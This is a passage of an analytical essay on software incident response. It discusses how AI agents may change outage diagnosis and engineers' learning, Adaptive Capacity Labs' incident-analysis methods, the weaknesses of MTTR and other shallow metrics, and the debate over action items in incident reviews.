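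His prediction that no agent will ever escape fixation rests mostly on the comparison with people, and it may be wrong. But Woods' theorem applies to any single agent, human or not, and an agent that can read all of a company's code still has to work out what the running system is doing. Adding agents may also help less than adding people. Allspaw's worry that engineers with identical mental models would have identical blind spots applies even more to copies of one AI model.

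AI is also giving responders more to do. GitHub, which stores code for much of the software industry, has struggled with a steep rise in activity that its technology chief, Vlad Fedorov, attributes to AI. Hochstein expects that GitHub will have to redesign parts of its system while outages keep taking engineers away from that work. He also expects people to be on call for the rest of his career.

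Whether people are the "unique source" of adaptive capacity depends largely on what that term means. If it means changing how one works when circumstances change, an agent that abandons a failed line of investigation and tries another has some. Hochstein wouldn't credit language models with adaptive capacity, though he grants that they can do impressive cognitive work. But he also reports that the tools sometimes get the diagnosis right, and unless all of those incidents were routine, "unique" is already too strong. Woods and Allspaw's weaker claim, that incident response depends on people, fits the evidence much better.

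### The five reasons when an agent wrote the code

We can only infer how far Cook's reasons apply to such agents. Agents most weaken the advantage responders get from having built the software themselves. A responder who only approved an agent's code knows less about the assumptions behind it, and may have no colleague who knows more. Companies have always had this problem with code written by people who have since left, but with agents it can affect code that is a day old.

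People still have good access to a system's internals when they work with AI agents, and that access may even improve. Cook's main reservation was that there is too much detail to search, and agents can read it quickly. After a large outage in October 2025, Amazon engineers used AI to check whether a formal model of their system matched its code. The incident responder still has to decide whether to believe what the agent reports.

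Failures will still expose mistaken beliefs, but people learn from them only if they take part in the repair or study it later. If an agent fixes a fault overnight and nobody reads its notes, no engineer's mental model improves. The community of practice could also suffer, because newcomers learn on small incidents, which are probably the ones a company would hand to an agent first. A company could train newcomers deliberately instead, as the company in Cook and Long's study did through its apprenticeship, but it would have to pay to teach them what they used to learn through ordinary work.

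The work is still demanding, as GitHub's troubles suggest. Engineers may be less prepared for the hardest incidents if they have had less practice on the easy ones.

### Above or below the line?

Cook's diagram has no obvious place for an agent that repairs software. The agent is software that people can't see directly and deal with through a screen, which would put it below the line of representation. But Woods and Allspaw describe the work above the line as observing, inferring, planning and intervening through representations, and an agent that reads logs and runs commands does this too.

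A responder is safer treating the agent as below the line. Its diagnosis is text on a screen and can be wrong, as the control panel was when it showed a healthy queue in the Travis CI case, so the responder has to judge it against other evidence. A researcher studying the incident would do better to record the agent's hypotheses along with those of the people involved, because the agent's may have misled the whole group.

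## How Adaptive Capacity Labs analyses incidents

An incident corrects the mental models of the people who worked on it, but most of their colleagues were elsewhere and learn nothing. Adaptive Capacity Labs makes its living by trying to spread the lessons further. On its home page, Adaptive Capacity Labs calls incidents "unplanned investments" and offers to improve the return on them. It sells four main things:

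- **Assessments** of how well a company learns from its incidents. Adaptive Capacity Labs' *Process and Scope of an Assessment* describes four cycles of about two weeks each. The firm first maps how the client logs, classifies and follows up its incidents. It then takes one or two of them and traces whether they influenced preparations for later trouble. The findings determine what happens in the other two cycles.
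- **Training and coaching.** Between an opening and a closing workshop, participants analyze incidents and run review meetings under the firm's guidance. In 2019 it also advertised a five-day public workshop in New York, for 16 to 24 people, at $6,000.
- **Independent analysis** at short notice, when an outage has attracted the attention of the board or the public.
- **Tools**, chiefly Churchkey, which helps analysts put the records of an incident in order. The firm holds six US patents on it.

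Adaptive Capacity Labs' clients have between 150 and more than 400,000 employees. Its *Company Profile* describes them without naming them. They include a Brazilian digital bank and the body that coordinates air traffic across Europe. The firm is tiny. In June 2026 its home page listed Allspaw, Beth Long, Woods and David Alderson, who teaches at the Naval Postgraduate School. The profile, from August 2026, has biographies of only Allspaw, Long and Colette Alexander, a former engineering manager at Spotify.

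### From chat messages to a write-up

An analysis begins with records of what people did and said at the time. In Adaptive Capacity Labs' *Jeli.io* (2020), Allspaw lists chat transcripts, recordings of calls, alerts, and the measurements and queries that responders consulted. Analysts use these to piece together a first version of events, mark the important decisions and choose whom to interview. They revise this version as they learn more.

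In the interviews, analysts try to find out what each responder knew and expected before anyone had the answer. They ask what people were sure of, what was ambiguous, what surprised them and how they knew whom to call. The show notes of the podcast This is Fine! include similar questions, such as whether the result of an action matched what the person expected. Cook had used this approach in medicine. In 1994 he, Johannesen and Woods published a study of how anesthesiologists responded to abnormal vital signs during an operation.

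A reviewer of the Logstash case from the 2017 workshop would do better to ask why switching to a backup server looked sensible to the engineers at the time. The switch may look like wasted time to someone who already knows that Logstash was at fault. In *Findings From The Field*, Allspaw (2020) urged engineers to record false leads like this one in detail. He said people follow leads of this kind because they are usually productive, and only hindsight shows which ones weren't.

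Allspaw thinks engineers have terrible instincts for interviewing and can't learn the skill from a book. After the interviews, the analysts look for themes and present them at a group review meeting. According to Adaptive Capacity Labs' *Incident Analysis Training and Coaching*, analysts should prepare material that encourages others to explore the incident, and be ready to redirect the discussion if it strays. Allspaw warns against leaving the analysis itself to the meeting, where the best-paid person's opinion may dominate. He would also wait at least a day before listing repairs (action items). He calls this delay "soak time" and compares it to solving a tricky bug by going for a walk.

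The last product is a write-up for people who weren't there. In the slides for his 2024 talk *Real Talk*, Allspaw compared template-based write-ups to coloring books. A newer worry is that language models will write them. In *I am dreading our LLM-written incident report future*, on Surfing Complexity, Hochstein admits that he wouldn't pick up a book marked as AI-generated, although he considers this irrational.

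### Why responders don't analyze their own incident

In Adaptive Capacity Labs' *What Progress In Learning From Incidents Actually Looks Like*, the text of a 2023 talk, Allspaw recommends assigning more than one analyst to each incident, ideally three, and choosing only people who weren't involved in the response. A responder already has their own account of what happened and may have a decision to defend. People with an unpopular view are more likely to share it with someone who has no stake in the outcome. For the same reason, Allspaw doesn't want analysts to recommend fixes or settle on one official account.

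He explains the number less fully, but it fits his and Cook's view that everyone's mental model has gaps, since one analyst may question what another takes for granted.

The drawback is that three people have to learn what the responders already know. Allspaw answers that midway through the work the three know more about the case than any one responder, because they have talked to several. That is plausible, but a company with a dozen engineers can hardly spare three of them, and Allspaw does not compare analyses by responders with analyses by outsiders.

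One example of what a second review can add comes from a 2023 conference talk in which Nora Jones compared two reviews of the same incident, according to a recap by the software company Chronosphere. The original review traced the incident back about 20 minutes and found two contributing factors, while the later one went back three weeks and found eight. But Jones founded Jeli, which sold software for this kind of analysis, and a second review that took more time would probably find more factors whoever carried it out.

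### When an incident begins and ends

The two reviews could disagree about when the incident started because nothing in the software marks the start. Cook argued in his essay that an incident begins when someone says it has begun and ends when someone says it is over. Adaptive Capacity Labs accordingly defines an incident as a set of activities, bounded in time, related to undesirable system behavior. Its staff have watched responders debate at length, while the trouble was still going on, whether it met their company's threshold for an incident. The decision mattered to the responders because declaring an incident would bring help but also create an audit trail and a lot of later work.

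Great Circle's *When declaring an incident becomes everyone’s favorite workaround* describes some employees who use this discretion to declare incidents because the company's normal processes are too slow, and others who hesitate to declare them because they aren't sure the problem is bad enough.

Even after the event, it can be hard to decide what to count. In Adaptive Capacity Labs' *Revisiting What We Think We Already Know* (2025), Allspaw discusses a public report from the virtual world Second Life about a fault that lasted a few hours and went away by itself, came back and went away again, then returned the next day. That could be counted as one incident or three, and the choice changes the average duration. He also mentions an incident at the software company Honeycomb that engineers detected only after it had ended, which would give it a negative repair time.

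Cook's point has limits, because a website can stop responding to customers at 3:12 whether or not anybody declares an incident, and the company can count the failed requests. But that count measures the outage, not the work people do on it, which may start earlier or finish much later.

The firm uses the argument to criticise what it calls shallow data, such as the number, severity and duration of incidents. In a 2018 post on the firm's website, Allspaw takes an incident that lasted 54 minutes and asks what anyone can learn from that number. The duration doesn't show whether people handled a hard problem well or an easy one badly, and averaging it with other durations loses even more information.

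Incident counts have a similar problem, because a rising count may be a sign of success. Great Circle's *The incident metrics mirage* (2026) points out that a growing company has more users, features and engineers every year, so it should expect more incidents.

### Evidence from the VOID

Courtney Nash tested part of this argument with the Verica Open Incident Database (VOID), a collection of public incident reports that she started. *Rethinking Reliability* (Nash, 2022) reported that it held almost 10,000 reports from 613 organizations. Most incidents were fairly short, but a minority lasted far longer. One company's average incident duration rose sharply for a quarter because of a 116-hour log update that hardly worried anyone.

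A few very long incidents can distort the mean time to resolve (MTTR), which many companies use to judge whether they are improving. A Google engineer had examined this by repeatedly splitting past incidents into two halves, shortening every incident in one half, and comparing the averages. Nash repeated the experiment with about 7,000 incidents from nine or ten companies. In about a third of the runs, the shortened incidents still had a longer average than the others.

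How damaging this is depends on how much shorter the incidents became, which Nash didn't specify in the talk. Suppose a company has 100 incidents before it buys a new tool and 100 after, and the standard deviation of their durations is twice the mean. If the tool shortens every incident by 10 percent, random variation in the difference between the two averages is nearly three times as large as the improvement, and the average will rise about 35 percent of the time. If the tool cuts every incident in half, the average will rise only about 1 percent of the time. So MTTR is nearly useless for detecting modest improvements, but a company with enough incidents could still use it to notice a dramatic one.

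Nash also found no correlation between duration and severity in about 7,000 incidents, apart from a tiny effect at two companies. This evidence is weaker than it looks because severity, as Allspaw himself says, is always negotiable. If the severity labels are unreliable, they may not correlate with duration even when longer outages do more harm.

Nash didn't work for Allspaw's firm, but she shares its outlook. She uses the term "shallow data" and recommends incident analysis as the alternative. Her figures on incident durations are still much better evidence than the firm's examples.

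### What the firm counts instead

In his 2020 talk, Allspaw summarized two years of observing clients and other companies. He thought the industry was bad at learning from incidents but considered itself good at it. Executives saw statistics and summaries, and worried more about how incidents reflected on them than about whether engineers learned anything. They also thought they helped when they joined a response, but the firm had not found this to be uniformly true anywhere.

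Many engineers treated incident reviews as a chore and recorded the technical solution but not what had made the incident difficult. Some wrote for their bosses, who didn't want to read that nobody knew what had happened. Engineers rarely read other teams' write-ups, which Allspaw thought reasonable because the write-ups weren't very useful.

Many engineers will recognize all this, but Allspaw didn't say how many companies he was describing or give any counts. The firm says clients call because they are in trouble, so they may well be worse at learning than the average company. He ended both lists by joking that the people concerned typically believe the observations don't apply to them, which makes disagreement count as confirmation.

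Adaptive Capacity Labs' *Markers of Progress in Incident Analysis* had already proposed better signs of learning. More people come to review meetings, including engineers and support staff who had nothing to do with the incident. Write-ups still get new readers months later, and new employees learn from them. Engineers cite the write-ups in design proposals, hiring plans and instructions for operating the software. Allspaw has also seen links to write-ups in code comments.

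Citations are the most convincing of these measures, because an engineer who cites an old incident in a new design has probably used it. Attendance is weaker evidence, because engineers may come for a good story, even if Allspaw is right that they skip optional meetings unless they are very interested. Managers could also manipulate attendance, as they can MTTR, by making it clear that they expect people to come. Allspaw seems to have anticipated this, since he told executives to track attendance and readership for a quarter without announcing it.

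Nash reported that a 12,000-person part of IBM had begun monthly meetings on incidents in 2022. Each drew 85 to 100 participants, and 27 people attended more than one. Most participants had therefore come only once, so the meetings reached different people each month, but fewer than 1 percent of the staff at a time.

### Indeed

Allspaw's main example of success is the job site Indeed. An engineer there, Alex Elman, began giving internal talks on resilience engineering in 2019. The next year he and Jason Koppe, who led site reliability, approached Adaptive Capacity Labs. They asked Indeed for three full-time analysts, a manager and a program manager, and got one position. Koppe took Adaptive Capacity Labs' training and finished the week exhausted, which persuaded him that the work needed full-time staff. By 2022 Indeed had seven full-time incident analysts for about 2,000 engineers.

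The firm was most interested in people who had neither responded to an incident nor analyzed it. A typical review meeting had 28 responders and analysts, plus others who came voluntarily from elsewhere in the company. People outside the analysis team also read the write-ups, and the analysts' internal newsletter had subscribers in customer service, finance, sales, marketing, legal and human resources as well as engineering. Teams asked for help with so many incidents that the analysts had to turn some down.

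Allspaw presented Indeed as an example of what can be done, and it does prove that a large company can interest its staff in other people's incidents. But he chose it for its success and said that some clients had been less enthusiastic. Indeed was not compared with a similar company that hadn't hired analysts. All the measures concern attention, and none shows that Indeed had fewer outages or ended them sooner. The firm would object that outage counts and durations are shallow data, but then it needs another way to show that the attention did any good. Some teams at Indeed also kept using MTTR to make decisions.

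Allspaw was also an early investor in Jeli, as he disclosed in 2020. Indeed was one of the companies that helped Jeli design its software. PagerDuty bought Jeli in November 2023, according to *Jeli*, a page by boldstart, another of its investors.

Indeed's analysts were still at work in 2023, when LeadDev's *Cheng Leong* profiled one of them. Morris (2025), in *Indeed and Glassdoor are cutting over 1,000 jobs*, reported that the two sister companies were laying off about 1,300 people and had cut 3,200 jobs in the past two years. If executives protect a team during cuts like these, that is stronger evidence of its value than letting it grow in good years.

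### Learning and fixing

Companies pay for reliable software, and many executives would rather have a list of repairs than a well-attended meeting. In *Learning from incidents is not the goal* (2023), Chris Evans argued that learning matters because it makes a business more successful. He had seen people recommend days or weeks of work on even the smallest incidents, and doubted that the return justified it. He agreed that MTTR is "fundamentally flawed" but thought its critics should first offer executives something more useful. Evans has a commercial interest too, since he co-founded incident.io, which sells incident software. But Adaptive Capacity Labs advertises a return on investment, so it is still fair to ask whether the work is worth the time.

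Allspaw distinguishes learning from fixing. He doesn't object to action items, but engineers tend to propose a repair as soon as they have a plausible guess, and a repair can only be as good as their understanding of the problem. Hochstein develops this point in *Why I don’t like discussing action items during incident reviews* (Surfing Complexity, 2024). He argues that a review meeting is a rare chance for people from many teams to compare their models of the system, and that discussing action items leaves less time for this. Teams will discuss repairs anyway when they plan their work, but they won't hold a second meeting to learn from the incident.

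One of incident.io's co-founders replied in *Why I like discussing actions items in incident reviews* that learning can't be separated from discussing fixes. Suppose the platform team proposes a database upgrade and another team objects that an old application needs the current version. Everybody has learned about a dependency by discussing a fix. The example is strong because Cook wanted reviews to uncover this kind of hidden connection. The co-founder also thinks that people with nothing to contribute should generally stay away, because responders speak less openly before a large audience. If so, the attendance that Adaptive Capacity Labs counts as progress could make the reviews worse.

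Hochstein, who favours learning from incidents (LFI), acknowledged in Surfing Complexity's *Why LFI is a tough sell* (2023) that it takes more time and skill than looking for a root cause, and that its advantages aren't obvious. The benefit comes when somebody makes a better decision later, and nobody knows when that will be. A reader added that the traditional method has the same problem, because a company can't count the outages it prevented.

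J. Paul Reed's research is the best available test of whether people learn anything from incident write-ups beyond a list of repairs. Reed, now an incident analyst, described it in the same issue of ACM Queue as Cook's essay. In an industry survey, 91 percent of respondents said the core purpose of their reviews was to collect action items. Reed then spent three months observing twelve engineers from one company's development, operations and security teams.

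Developers searched the write-ups for root causes and for requirements for new features. Operations engineers looked for trends and material for their documentation, and security engineers used the same write-ups to decide where to direct their efforts. All three groups also used them to correct their understanding of how the software and the company worked.

In one case, a security engineer had disabled some options in a networking library that the whole company used. Days later, another team released a new version of its program and caused an outage. The analysis showed that the security team did not know which versions of its library were in use. A review aimed only at repairing the one program could easily have missed this. The company began tracking the versions, and the security team started asking teams with old ones why they hadn't upgraded.

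Reed's study therefore supports Allspaw's claim that a broader review can lead to better repairs, but gives less support to keeping repairs out of the meeting. The teams in the study usually identified action items before the meeting, but still discussed them there when they needed more context. What they learned about the library was valuable largely because they acted on it. They could also decide not to fix something and accept a few small outages if other work mattered more.

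*Maps, Context, and Tribal Knowledge* (Reed, 2018), the thesis behind the article, calls the findings "existence proofs". Reed deliberately chose a high-performing company and didn't measure whether its outages became rarer or shorter. *Incident Review @ Infra Eng* (lethain, 2023), from an engineering newsletter, suggests checking whether review meetings change a company's plans for making its software more reliable, a measure that might satisfy both sides.
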